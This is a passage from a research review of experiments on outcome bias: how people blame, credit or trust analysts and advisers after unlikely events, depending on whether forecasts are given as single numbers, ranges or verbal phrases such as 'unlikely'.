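When judging particular attacks, however, a further 111 students thought terrorists more likely to use a truck bomb than a hijacked aircraft (4.70 against 3.69 on a scale from 0 to 10), but said they would blame the government more for failing to stop the aircraft (3.50 against 2.90 on a scale from 0 to 6). Experts showed a similar tendency. Members of the Decision Analysis Society work in a profession that teaches people to weigh consequences by their probability, yet their budget priorities correlated more strongly with blame (0.63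 on average) than with likelihood (0.23).

In the last study, 180 adults considered 12 possible attacks, from a cyber attack to a nuclear explosion. Some saw a ranking of the attacks by likelihood. The researchers said it came from experts, but they had compiled it from the answers of 20 members of the public. The ranking led people to give likelier attacks higher budget priority, raising the correlation between likelihood and priority from about zero to 0.67. The correlation between likelihood and blame was 0.00 without the ranking and 0.03 with it.

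McGraw and colleagues conclude that officials face a dilemma, because the policy that best protects the public may not best protect officials from blame. They suggest long or fixed terms of office, like those of judges, as one remedy.

The evidence that the ranking affected budgets and blame differently is weaker than those correlations suggest. About 18 people made each kind of judgement, and when the researchers analysed individuals instead of group averages, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The attacks were also imaginary, and no policy makers took part. The study did not test whether a stated probability would have reduced blame, because it used a ranking, and the least likely of 12 attacks could have a chance of one in ten or one in a million.

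### Blame for a lottery

Answers on a rating scale have no consequences for anyone, but the experiment in *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013) used real money. In each round, one student (the agent) chose between a lottery and a certain payment on behalf of another (the principal). In the first round, the choice was between $9 for certain and a 25% chance of $30. After each choice, everyone watched the roll of a four-sided die that decided the lottery, so the principal learned what the lottery would have paid even if the agent had turned it down.

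The principal then decided how to split as much as $15 of the experimenters' money between the agent and another randomly chosen agent. Principals could not keep any of it, and no pair met twice.

When the agent chose the certain payment, principals received the same amount whatever the die showed. They still gave the agent $1.67 less, on average, if the lottery would have won. When the agent chose the lottery, principals gave $4.42 less after a loss than after a win, even after the researchers adjusted for the principal's own winnings and for how good a bet the lottery was.

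Disappointment alone can't explain this, because a principal in a bad mood should have given less to both agents, but principals who gave their own agent less tended to give the other agent more. Principals also took the quality of the choice into account, giving about 49 cents more for every extra dollar of expected value in the agent's choice.

In two further versions, principals paid with their own money. The penalty for turning down a winning lottery shrank to $0.79 when each dollar they gave cost them a dollar, and to $1.07 when it cost them 33 cents.

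Gurdal and colleagues explain the blame as a sensible habit applied in the wrong situation. Suppose an adviser who works hard makes the right call 80% of the time and a lazy one 50% of the time, and that hard work costs the adviser the equivalent of $3. If the minister can't observe the work, a flat fee gives the adviser no reason to do it. A bonus of at least $10 for a right call does, because a 30-percentage-point increase in the chance of getting $10 is worth $3. The minister can then be confident that the adviser works hard, but the adviser will still lose the bonus 20% of the time through bad luck.

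Economists call this a principal-agent problem with hidden effort. The decision maker can rationally commit to penalising bad outcomes, even when the adviser is known to have done nothing wrong, because the penalty makes effort worthwhile for the adviser. Gurdal and colleagues propose that people are so used to these relationships that they respond in the same way when a die roll decides the outcome.

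The model also predicts that the less likely a gamble was to win, the more generously principals will reward a win compared with a safe choice that turned out well. The payments fitted this pattern, but relief at avoiding a probable loss could also produce it, and the experiment did not measure what principals believed about their agents' effort.

### When it is reasonable to judge by the outcome

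The best defence of judging advisers by outcomes is that an outcome can be evidence of things the decision maker could not see. A minister seldom knows everything an adviser read, or how carefully the adviser read it. If a coup follows a reassuring estimate, it becomes more likely that the adviser ignored a warning or did little work. Baron and Hershey agree that when the outcome is the only information available, it is reasonable to suspect that a bad outcome came from a bad decision. The experiments differ in how well they rule out the possibility that participants were making this inference.

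| Experiment | Could the outcome reveal private information or unseen effort? |
|---|---|
| Fischhoff, guessing other students' answers | No. The other students had read the same account. |
| Baron and Hershey, heart operation, and the replication by Aiyer and colleagues | Possibly. Participants might assume that the physician knew more about the patient. |
| Baron and Hershey, predicted competence | Only if students disbelieved the instructions, which said that the physician knew nothing more and did not operate. |
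| Gurdal and colleagues, lottery | No. Principals saw the odds, the agent's choice and the die. |
| McGraw and colleagues, terrorist attacks | Yes. Participants could suspect that the government had missed intelligence or been careless. |

Baron and Hershey also ran two experiments with games of chance. In one, a man could take $200 or spin a fair roulette wheel for an 80% chance of $300. Students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. They knew that they had all the information he had.

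In the other, a student chose between an ordinary deck of cards and a "mystery" deck with an unknown share of red cards. A red card won $20 for the student and for the participant judging the choice. The student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made more sense after a loss, because a black card suggested that the mystery deck held few red ones. Of the participants who saw the student win both draws, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them again and one became less willing. Of those who saw the student lose both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing, even though the student had a better reason to switch.

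These experiments show that people penalise bad luck even when the outcome contains no information about the person they are judging, but not how far ministers overreact to a real surprise. In most of the experiments, the experimenters supplied the correct probability, so the outcome should not have changed the judgement at all. An adviser who gives a coup a 10% chance is estimating the probability and could be wrong, so some loss of trust after a coup is justified. To measure overreaction, an experiment would have to compare how far trust falls with how far it should fall.

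The argument from hidden effort can justify tying an adviser's pay to results, but not the belief that an unlucky adviser is less competent. It also holds only if advisers who expect blame work harder instead of exaggerating every risk.

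## Ranges compared with single numbers after an unlikely disaster

An adviser who thinks a coup is unlikely can say "10%" or "about 10%, but it could be as low as 1% or as high as 20%". The most direct evidence on which answer people forgive more readily after an unlikely disaster comes from *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, 2007), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Oregon. In its last experiment, participants blamed analysts somewhat less when they had given a range rather than a single number, and rated them as considerably more credible. But the difference in blame could easily be due to chance, and the dissertation's tables give a reason to doubt the difference in credibility.

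### How the experiment worked

Dieckmann paid 81 people $14 each for about an hour. Most were undergraduates, and about a quarter already had a degree. They read about four terrorist bombings, one at a time: outside a federal building in Washington, on a train in Chicago, on a passenger ship in New York and at a sporting event in Los Angeles. Each bomb had killed more than 900 people. Participants also read that extra security would most likely have prevented each attack, and that politicians had begun to criticise the intelligence community.

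After each account, participants read the intelligence report that senior decision makers had received three weeks before the attack. It described evidence such as an intercepted phone call or a suspicious purchase, then warned that a militant group might attack that target. One of the four reports contained nothing more. The other three added a worst-case estimate of the damage and the chance of an attack within six months, which was 1% in one report, 5% in another and 10% in the third.

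Each participant saw these chances in only one of three wordings, with 27 people in each group:

- An external point estimate gave the probability as a fact about the world, as in "the probability is 5%".
- An internal point estimate gave it as the analysts' own belief, as in "we are 5% sure".
- A range gave a best estimate with a lower and an upper limit, such as 5%, but possibly as low as 0.5% or as high as 10%.

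The range group always saw a single number too, so the experiment does not show how people treat an adviser who says "0.5% to 10%" and declines to narrow it.

Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how much blame the analysts deserved. The question opened with a statement that some people were already blaming the intelligence community, which may have raised the ratings in every group. Participants also rated from 0 to 10 how trustworthy, accurate, fair, complete and unbiased the report seemed, and the average of these five ratings was the measure of credibility.

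### Blame

| Wording | No probability | 1% | 5% | 10% | Average of the three reports with a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External point estimate | 5.19 | 5.19 | 5.11 | 4.85 | 5.05 |
| Internal point estimate | 4.17 | 5.13 | 4.80 | 4.41 | 4.78 |
| Range | 4.67 | 4.69 | 3.70 | 4.04 | 4.14 |

Blame averaged 4.14 in the range group, about 0.8 points lower than in the two point-estimate groups combined. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten (p = .10). Calculated from the reported statistics, the margin of error runs from about 1.7 points less blame for ranges to about 0.2 points more.

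The first column of the table shows how much ratings can differ by chance in groups this small. The report without a probability was the same for everyone, yet the external group gave it 1.02 points more blame than the internal group did. That chance difference is larger than the apparent effect of ranges.

The experiment did not support Fox and Irwin's suggestion that the internal wording attracts more blame. The internal group assigned slightly less blame than the external group, but the difference was not significant (p = .63).

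Leaving out the probability did not reduce blame for the analysts, which averaged 4.67 for the narrative-only reports and 4.66 for the reports with a probability. Dieckmann had thought that a report without a number might draw less blame because readers would have nothing definite to call wrong. Analysts may fear giving numbers for the same reason. The narrative-only reports also lacked the worst-case estimate, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the probability. A probability far below 1% might also have drawn more blame than giving none.

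Participants showed less hindsight bias when the report included a number. They estimated how likely they would have thought the attack was if they had read the report beforehand. Their estimates averaged 61% for the narrative-only report, and 43%, 48% and 53% for the reports that gave 1%, 5% and 10%. All of these look inflated. In an earlier experiment in the dissertation, 87 people, mostly graduate and law students, read the same reports without learning of any attack. Their estimates averaged 28% for the narrative-only report and 22% to 26% for the others. The two experiments used different people, but a difference in education is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

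Participants also blamed analysts less when the stated probability was higher. Across the three wordings, average blame fell from 5.00 at 1% to 4.43 at 10% (p = .049). McGraw and colleagues, by contrast, found that highlighting an attack's prior likelihood did not affect blame. Dieckmann takes the fall in blame as a sign that some participants misunderstood probability, since one attack can't prove a 1% estimate wrong. That seems too harsh. An attack is stronger evidence against an analyst who gave it a 1% chance than against one who gave it 10%, so a careful judge would also distinguish between them.

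Participants who expected an attack to do more harm assigned more blame for it, although the scale of the harm is weak evidence of how well the analysts had estimated the attack's probability. People with weaker numerical skills also assigned more blame overall.

### Whether higher numbers explain the lower blame

An analyst who gives a range with a best estimate of 5% also mentions 10%. Participants blamed analysts less when they gave higher probabilities, so they might have blamed analysts who gave ranges less only because the ranges included a larger number.

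People sometimes focus on the top of a range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment by Johnson and Slovic in which participants read that the cancer risk from a chemical in drinking water was most likely 1 in a million, but could be as low as zero or as high as 10 in a million. About half thought the highest figure was the correct one.

Dieckmann checked this explanation by comparing a range with a single estimate equal to its upper limit. Average blame was 3.70 for the range, which had a best estimate of 5% and an upper limit of 10%. For a single estimate of 10%, it was 4.85 in the external group and 4.41 in the internal group. Even if every reader had treated the range as 10%, the larger number would not explain the whole difference.

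The same comparison at the next lower probability gives weaker support. Average blame was 4.69 for the range with a best estimate of 1% and an upper limit of 5%, only slightly below the 5.11 and 4.80 for a plain 5%. The dissertation reports no significance test for either comparison. Its text and printed materials also differ on whether the 10% range went up to 30% or 20%, but this does not affect the comparisons.

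The hindsight estimates are better evidence that the upper limits were not responsible. If the range group had focused on those limits, its members should have thought the reports conveyed a higher chance of attack. But on average they said they would have given the attacks a 47% chance, compared with 49% in the external group and 48% in the internal group.

Dieckmann suggests instead that a single number looks more wrong than a range because it looks more precise. By Friedman and Zeckhauser's argument, judging the single number more harshly would be a mistake, because the attack should count about equally against an estimate of 5% and a range around 5%.

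A more charitable explanation is that participants shifted some of the blame for the attack from the analysts to officials. A wide range can show officials that the evidence is weak, which may be a reason to collect more of it or to pay for extra security anyway. If they do neither, they may deserve some of the blame. Participants had just read that extra security would probably have prevented the attack, so they could have reasoned this way. However, they answered questions only about the analysts, so the experiment did not measure whether they blamed anyone else.

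### Credibility

The difference in credibility was larger than the difference in blame, and much less likely to be chance (p = .001).

| Wording | No probability | 1% | 5% | 10% | Average of the three reports with a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External point estimate | 5.58 | 4.97 | 5.16 | 5.55 | 5.23 |
| Internal point estimate | 5.68 | 5.06 | 5.83 | 6.41 | 5.77 |
| Range | 6.85 | 6.33 | 6.44 | 6.89 | 6.55 |

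The range group rated the narrative-only report (first column) at 6.85, compared with 5.58 and 5.68 in the other groups, even though that report contained no range. This gap of about 1.2 points was slightly larger than the gap of about 1.05 points on the reports that did contain ranges.

Ranges did not improve credibility when each group's rating of the narrative-only report is used as its baseline. Adding a probability lowered credibility by 0.35 points in the external group and by 0.30 in the range group, and raised it by 0.09 in the internal group.

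That conclusion might underestimate the effect of ranges, because they may have raised the baseline too. Someone who had already read two or three reports with ranges might have decided that the analysts were candid, and then rated the narrative-only report higher as well. Subtracting the baseline would then hide a real effect. Alternatively, the 27 people in the range group may have been more trusting to begin with. Random assignment makes groups alike only on average, so a group that small can still be unusual.

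The 1.2-point gap on the narrative-only report is some evidence for spillover, because the reported averages and the spread of the ratings suggest that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. But an unusually trusting group would also have given high ratings to the reports with ranges. One unlucky draw of participants could produce both results, so the p-value of .001 is not separate evidence that ranges work.

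The order of the reports is weak evidence against spillover explaining the whole gap. Dieckmann randomised the order, so about a quarter of the range group should have read the narrative-only report before seeing any range, and spillover could not have affected them. If spillover explained the whole gap, the gap should therefore have been smaller on the narrative-only report than on the others, but it was slightly larger. With so few participants, the margin of error is wide enough to allow either explanation.

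A better test would include only people who read the narrative-only report first. If those in the range group still gave it higher ratings, the groups must have differed from the start. Appendix D of the dissertation reproduces the questions and the accounts of the attacks, but it contains no analysis by reading order. Only about seven people in each group would have read the narrative-only report first, too few for a firm answer.

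The earlier experiment with 87 people used the same wordings and credibility scale, but no attack had happened. The range group rated the narrative-only report at 5.29, close to the external group's 5.23 and somewhat above the internal group's 4.78. It gave the reports with probabilities an average rating of 4.94, lower than the 5.30 and 5.09 in the other two groups. If ranges do make analysts look candid and so improve readers' opinions of their other reports, the effect seems to occur only after a disaster. That is possible, because candour about uncertainty may matter more once something has gone wrong. But the same pattern could also appear if the second experiment happened to put more trusting people in the range group.

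The finding on blame does not have this problem, because the range group's average blame for the narrative-only report (4.67) was almost the same as the average of the other two groups (4.68). If the range group had been generous in general, it would probably have assigned less blame too, so if the group was unusual, it was more in its trust than in its leniency. Across all participants, those who thought the analysts more credible blamed them only slightly less, and the correlation (−0.16) was not significant.

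Neither result measures how far trust falls after one surprise, because nobody rated the analysts before and after the same attack. Participants also read about four successful attacks in a row, three of which had followed estimates of 1%, 5% and 10%. If one well-calibrated agency had made those three estimates about unrelated plots, the chance of all three attacks happening would have been 1 in 20,000. A reader who took the reports as one agency's record should have lost nearly all trust in it. Average credibility ratings stayed near the middle of the scale, so participants probably treated each report as a separate story.

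### What a range costs before the attack

Analysts who use ranges to avoid blame may communicate the probability less clearly. In the experiment without attacks, readers estimated the probability themselves after each report. A few very high answers distorted the averages, so Dieckmann also calculated the typical answer using a method that gives little weight to extreme ones.

| Stated chance or best estimate | Typical answer after an external point estimate | Typical answer after a range |
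|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| 5% | 8.2% | 13.1% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 24.1% |

Readers who saw a single number typically gave answers fairly close to it, and their answers rose as the number rose. Readers who saw a range gave higher answers, which did not follow the order of the stated chances. A test of whether ranges made people less sensitive to the stated chance fell just short of significance (p = .06). The answer form went up in steps of five percentage points, which made it awkward to answer 1%, but every group used the same form.

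Ranges had one advantage here, in that readers' estimates depended less on how convincing they found the story when a report contained a range. This surprised Dieckmann, who had expected people to rely more on the story when the numbers were harder to use.

People who deal with official advice may not want ranges either. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) describes five focus groups held for the European Food Safety Authority. The 39 participants included policy makers, technical experts and campaigners. Only four preferred an approximate probability given as a range, while more chose "about 80%" or a description in words. They were stating preferences about wording before any prediction had turned out well or badly.

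### The published version and the lack of a replication

*The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) reports three studies with mock intelligence forecasts. It concludes that "decisionmakers" tended to assign less blame and more credibility to forecasts with ranges when judging them in hindsight. The studies match three of the dissertation's experiments in subject and findings, and the article's summary mentions no new sample, so it is safest to count the two as one body of evidence. The "decisionmakers" in the dissertation were mostly students, not officials.

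Dieckmann and colleagues also conclude that people are not necessarily averse to ambiguity when they read forecasts. That conclusion is reasonable for the blame ratings, which show no sign that people punish an adviser for admitting doubt. It is less secure for credibility because the range group had a high baseline.

No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. In later experiments that compared numbers with words, credibility held up about equally well after an unlikely event whether the forecast was a single number or a range. That counts against a large credibility advantage for ranges.

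If the true difference in blame is about 0.8 points, a replication with the same design would need roughly 230 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Giving each participant only one report would rule out spillover between reports but require more participants. Researchers could also include a range without a best estimate, a likely event that fails to happen and a false alarm, none of which the original experiment covered.

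### Reading a range to suit one's wishes

Dieckmann's later work found another difficulty with ranges, which is that people interpret them differently. In three studies reported in *At Home on the Range*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) found that people varied widely in how they imagined the values inside a numerical range. The pattern was similar whether the range described a probability or an outcome. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, most people thought either that all the values were equally likely or that those near the middle were more likely, while some thought the values at the two ends were most likely. More people favoured the middle when the range came with a best estimate or a bell-shaped curve.

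People who weigh the ends of a range differently will infer different single probabilities from it. Suppose an analyst gives an attack a chance of "1% to 20%" with no best estimate. An official who thinks the low end is three times as plausible as the high end might calculate ¾ × 1% + ¼ × 20%, or about 6%. An official with the opposite weights would get about 15%, and both could claim to have followed the advice.

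People may give more weight to the values in a range that suit them. *Seeing what you want to see* (2017), which Dieckmann also worked on, reported two studies in which people's motivations and worldviews affected how they thought the values were distributed within an ambiguous range. The topics included climate change and gun laws in the United States, according to *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for numerical skill and fluid intelligence, the general ability to reason through new problems. It weakened when they made the correct interpretation clear.

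The studies did not involve disasters or blame, but the same habit could lead to disputes after a surprise. Before an attack, an official who did not want to pay for extra security could treat "1% to 20%" as close to 1%. Afterwards, the analyst could point to the 20% as a warning, while the official insisted that the report had been reassuring. A range might then protect the analyst from blame by some people and expose them to blame by others, depending on what each wanted to believe. Dieckmann compared average blame, which would not reveal such a split.

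Advisers can leave less room for this by giving a central estimate and explaining how the values in the range are distributed around it, as Hart and colleagues recommend. They also warn that a substantial minority of readers will focus on the ends of any range, some of them deliberately, to influence political decisions. A written best estimate would not stop those readers, but anyone reviewing the advice later could check the readers' accounts against that fixed number.

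## Numbers compared with words when the estimate looks wrong

Dieckmann's experiments compared two ways of giving a number, but many advisers avoid numbers and say only that a coup is "unlikely". In later experiments, advisers who said "unlikely" lost more credibility when the event happened than advisers who said "20%". When the event did not happen, the advisers who said "unlikely" were judged more credible.

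### Which way a phrase points

"Unlikely" and "a 20% chance" can describe the same probability, but "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, while "a 20% chance" usually draws attention to it happening. Psychologists call this property directionality. The difference is easier to hear when the sentence continues with a reason. "A coup is unlikely because" leads to a reason why there won't be one, such as a loyal army, whereas "There is a 20% chance of a coup because" leads to a reason why there might be, such as unpaid soldiers.

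A phrase's direction doesn't depend on the probability it describes. "A small chance" describes a low probability but draws attention to the event happening, while "not entirely certain" describes a high one but draws attention to the event not happening. Low percentages can be ambiguous because people interpret them partly by how common the event is. A 20% chance of a coup would alarm most ministers because coups are rare, but a 20% chance of rain in a wet month sounds like good news.

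Listeners can also use direction to infer what they should do. Someone whose friend says there is "some chance" of coming to dinner will probably cook for one more, but probably won't if the friend says it is "doubtful".

### Eruptions, floods and forest fires

Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, report three online experiments on how much credibility an adviser loses when an unlikely event happens. In the first, participants read about an erupting volcano 3 km from a capital city. A volcanologist gave the chance that lava would flow 3.5 km. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how knowledgeable the volcanologist seemed and how much they trusted the volcanologist to give complete and unbiased information. The average of these two ratings measured credibility. Participants then learned that the lava had flowed further than 3.5 km, and gave both ratings again. The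 other experiments used the same procedure with a flood or a forest fire.

| Scenario | Participants | Formats compared | Loss of credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 291 | "Unlikely"; 20%; "unlikely (20%)"; "20% (unlikely)" | Greater for "unlikely" and "unlikely (20%)" than for 20% alone |
| Flood or forest fire | 243 | "Unlikely"; 20%; 10% to 30% | Greater for "unlikely" than for either numerical format |
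| Flood or forest fire | 246 | 20%; 15% to 25%; 10% to 30% | No significant difference |

Advisers lost credibility whichever format they used. In the first two experiments, the format explained 8% to 9% of the variation in how much credibility they lost, and 22% to 23% of the variation in how correct participants thought the prediction was. Before participants knew the outcome, the format made no reliable difference to the advisers' credibility.

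Ranges did about as well as single numbers. Jenkins and colleagues had expected ranges to do better, because a single figure might seem too precise for a natural hazard. They had also expected a wide range to suit the forest fire, which people thought harder to predict than the flood, but the results didn't support that either.

These experiments fill two gaps in Dieckmann's work by measuring credibility before and after the same event and by using ranges without a best estimate. But they did not measure blame. With about 80 people per format, each experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or larger, so ranges may have a smaller advantage or disadvantage that went undetected.

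Less numerate participants lowered their ratings more in the third experiment, but in the volcano experiment the more numerate participants tended to lower theirs more.

On average, the format of the forecast made no significant difference to what participants said they would do. They imagined receiving the same forecast again two years after the disaster, and decided whether to evacuate the city or how much to pay to insure belongings worth £5,000. They were keener to evacuate and willing to pay more than before. The evacuation question was a weak test because participants gave up nothing by choosing to leave, and many explained that it was better to be safe than sorry. It is still unclear whether an adviser who loses credibility by saying "unlikely" also loses influence.

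### Whether "unlikely" deserves the harsher judgement

Judging "unlikely" more harshly than "20%" would be reasonable if people took "unlikely" to mean a much lower chance, such as 5%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a 5% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.90, compared with 0.64 for a 20% forecast.

Some evidence suggests that people do read the word this way. *Communicating Uncertainty*, a thesis by Jenkins, describes experiments in which participants saw a chart of past outcomes of a natural hazard and completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the lava will extend __ km". Most chose a distance greater than any on the chart, as if "unlikely" described something that never happens. A minister who understood the word that way would have good reason to feel misled if an "unlikely" coup took place.

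The mixed formats make this defence less convincing. An adviser who says "unlikely (20% likelihood)" has stated the probability, so a fair judge should treat the forecast like a plain "20% likelihood". Yet advisers lost more credibility with participants when the word came first. Some participants may have let the word override the number, because people also tend to read "unlikely (20%)" as close to 0%.

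Putting the percentage before the word nearly removes that misreading. In the volcano experiment, participants also rated "20% likelihood (unlikely)" as more correct than "unlikely" alone. Intelligence agencies whose rules attach percentages to likelihood words could easily adopt this order.

### A forecast about a share price

Two explanations could account for the advantage of numbers after an unlikely event. People may prefer advisers who use numbers, as several earlier studies suggest, or they may judge advisers by whether the outcome matches the direction of the phrase. Both explanations predict that "20%" will do better than "unlikely" when the event happens.

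An earlier paper by the same team, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (2017), suggests that people don't always prefer numbers. Numbers did better than words when an "unlikely" event happened, but not when a "likely" event failed to happen. This fits directionality, because "likely" and a high percentage both draw attention to the event happening.

Separating the explanations also required testing forecasts that turned out right. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, did this with a story about a financial adviser. The adviser said that a company's stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or gave it "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance". Participants read that they had followed the forecast, buying the stock after a high estimate and not buying it after a low one. They then learned that the stock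 had risen or fallen substantially.

The 258 participants, all Americans or Canadians recruited online, rated how accurate the forecast was, how much they would trust the adviser in future, and how much credit or blame the adviser deserved. Collins and Mandel combined the three answers into one credibility score, in which blame lowered the score, so their results cannot show whether wording affects blame differently from trust.

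They repeated the experiment with 601 people, changing the numbers to 25% and 75%. The table gives the difference between the formats in standard deviations.

| Estimate | What the stock did | 258 participants | 601 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Rose, so the estimate looked wrong | Number better by 0.96 | Number better by 0.80 |
| Low | Fell, so the estimate looked right | Word better by 0.80 | Word better by 0.46 |
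| High | Rose or fell | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Directionality can explain why "unlikely" did better when the stock fell, which a general preference for numbers cannot. Someone who hears that a stock is "unlikely" to rise takes this as advice not to buy, and gives the adviser credit if the price falls. "A 20% chance" of a substantial rise is harder to interpret, and might sound like a reason to buy if such rises are rare. Participants in the larger experiment rated low numbers as less clear than "unlikely" about whether to invest, although they found numbers clearer about the probability itself.

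In the smaller experiment, the outcome had little effect on the credibility of an adviser who had said "20%". A careful judge would react similarly, since one outcome is weak evidence of whether such an estimate was accurate. But participants may have reacted mildly only because they weren't sure what the adviser was recommending.

Collins and Mandel also checked whether people had read "unlikely" as a much lower probability than 25%. They asked participants for an equivalent percentage, and the average answer was 48%. That seems to rule out the lower reading, but 48% is a strange average for "unlikely", and the answers varied widely. Some participants may have given the chance that the stock would not rise. If so, many people could have thought "unlikely" meant 10% or less despite the high average.

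The researchers also make a stronger claim, that people judge advisers by the advice they think they heard and hardly at all by the accuracy of the probability. They measured accuracy as the distance between the estimate and the outcome, so a 25% estimate had an error of 0.75 if the stock rose and 0.25 if it did not. Larger errors went with lower credibility (a correlation of −0.40 for numbers and −0.26 for words). Both correlations disappeared once the researchers controlled for how clear the implied advice had seemed and whether it had turned out well.

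That analysis is weaker evidence about numerical forecasts than it appears, because the only numerical estimates were 25% and 75%. The error was always 0.25 when the forecast looked right and 0.75 when it looked wrong, so it only distinguished right from wrong. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would judge a 5% estimate more harshly than a 25% one. Dieckmann's participants, however, did assign more blame for lower estimates.

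The word "chance" may also explain part of the result. It appeared only in the numerical forecasts, and one of the paper's reviewers suggested that the word itself draws attention to the event happening. Collins and Mandel think the word is neutral, and propose testing this with the phrase "unlikely chance". The results might also differ for a forecast about saving lives, because the story was about making money.

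### Words that point the other way

Researchers can also test directionality by comparing one verbal phrase with another. For their poster *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, Jenkins and Harris gave 436 people an expert's forecast of how far a flood would spread. When the chance was low, the expert said it was "doubtful" or that there was a "small chance" that the water would travel 7 km, and it did. When the chance was high, the expert said "good chance" or "not entirely definite", and the water did not travel that far.

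If directionality matters, forecasts using "doubtful" and "good chance" should be judged more harshly, because both phrases point away from what happened. Participants did rate those forecasts as less correct and found the outcomes more surprising. But direction affected credibility only at high probabilities, where an expert who had said "good chance" lost more credibility than one who had said "not entirely definite".

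Part of that difference may be fair. In pilot studies, people took "good chance" to mean 80% and "not entirely definite" to mean 70%, so "good chance" was further from the outcome when no flood came. The two low phrases were closer in meaning, at 25% for "doubtful" and 30.5% for "small chance". This may help explain the weaker effect at low probabilities, although Jenkins and Harris suggest that "small chance" is ambiguous about whether it points towards the event happening or not happening.

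*Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty* (Jenkins and Harris, 2020) reports that the mismatch also lowers credibility when the more probable outcome happens. If no flood comes, an adviser who warned of "a small chance" of one may therefore seem less credible than an adviser who called it "doubtful", even if both meant the same probability. People would then be treating a justified warning as a false alarm because of its wording.

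### Vague estimates and their critics

Many intelligence analysts fear that giving clear probabilities will expose them to unfair criticism. In *War and Chance*, Friedman draws on a survey experiment and a review of past intelligence failures to suggest that this belief may be "exactly backward". A vague estimate lets critics make a judgement seem worse than it was. After a coup, a minister who had read "unlikely" could claim to have understood it as "almost impossible", which would be much harder to do with a written 30%.

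The Joint Chiefs gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote their report later said that he had meant the phrase as a warning, and that the Chiefs had put the odds of success at about three in ten. President John F. Kennedy took the phrase as an endorsement. After the invasion failed, he complained that the Chiefs "had just sat there nodding, saying it would work". He would have found that complaint harder to sustain if they had written "30%".

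"Fair chance" was a problem both because it was vague and because it pointed towards success, so it is hard to separate Friedman's explanation from directionality in this case. The flood experiment separates them better, since "doubtful" and "small chance" are both vague, yet participants judged "doubtful" to be less correct after the flood. Critics may exploit a vague phrase most easily when it also points away from what happened.

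A CIA officer who reviewed the book under the pen name Charles Heard describes its historical evidence more cautiously. According to Heard, the record suggests that analysts are blamed for failing to deal seriously with uncertainty as often as for being specific. Heard also points out that policy makers tend to remember their own history flatteringly, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on a complaint like Kennedy's.

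### What a number costs when nothing happens

Numbers protect an adviser best when an event the adviser called improbable happens, which is the less common outcome if the adviser is well calibrated. Based on Collins and Mandel's larger experiment, a well-calibrated adviser who said "25%" instead of "unlikely" would gain about 0.80 standard deviations of credibility in the one forecast out of four where the event happened, but lose about 0.46 in each of the other three, or 1.38 in total. On this rough count, "unlikely" is better for the adviser's reputation over time.

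The count assumes that the decision maker judges every forecast and that the gains and losses add up, which nobody has tested. If ministers review estimates only after disasters, the advantage of using numbers is the one that matters. An adviser who reports every month to the same attentive official may have an incentive to use words instead.

When a likely event fails to happen, advisers who gave a number also seem to be judged no less harshly than those who used words. If bin Laden had not been in the Abbottabad compound, an intelligence chief who had said "95%" would probably have been judged no less harshly than one who had said "almost certain", although the experiments tested only less extreme estimates.

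Collins and Mandel still recommend numbers for intelligence work, mainly because analysts are supposed to inform policy makers without steering their decisions, and "unlikely" conveys a recommendation more clearly than "25%" does. They argue that if a policy maker wants advice on what to do, the analyst should give it explicitly and keep it separate from the probability.

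## How confidence and track record affect trust over time

Decision makers judge an adviser well before any outcome can confirm or contradict the advice. At that stage, advisers who say they are unsure of themselves lose some standing, but those who express uncertainty as a range or a percentage generally don't. Once outcomes are known, people lose trust in advisers whose confidence was badly misplaced. They are worse at noticing mild overconfidence, partly because only a long record reveals it.

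### Before anyone knows the outcome

In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) separated the adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples from some of the studies, in which participants predicted the results of that day's sports games with help from an adviser. Some advisers said that the Chicago Cubs would win, some began with "I am not sure, but I think", and others gave the Cubs a 57% chance. For basketball, an adviser might give a range for the two teams' combined score, such as 197 to 217 points.

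Participants thought less of advisers who said they were not sure. But they rated advisers who gave percentages or ranges at least as highly as those who made definite predictions, and most chose the uncertain advice when they had to pick between two advisers.

This resembles the earlier result that a manager earned more trust by saying "it is very uncertain" than "I am very uncertain". "I am not sure" describes the adviser's own knowledge, while "a 57% chance" describes the game, and anyone familiar with baseball knows that single games are hard to predict. This explanation is incomplete, because participants also disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably", which describes the game too.

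People have no money at stake when they only rate an adviser, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, ran 12 further experiments in which a total of 17,615 participants earned more for accurate answers. In a typical experiment, participants predicted the total points in several American football games and then saw a statistical model's best guess for each game, such as 45 points. Half of them also saw a prediction interval, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. For each game, they chose whether their own prediction or the model's would count towards a bonus of up to 25 cents.

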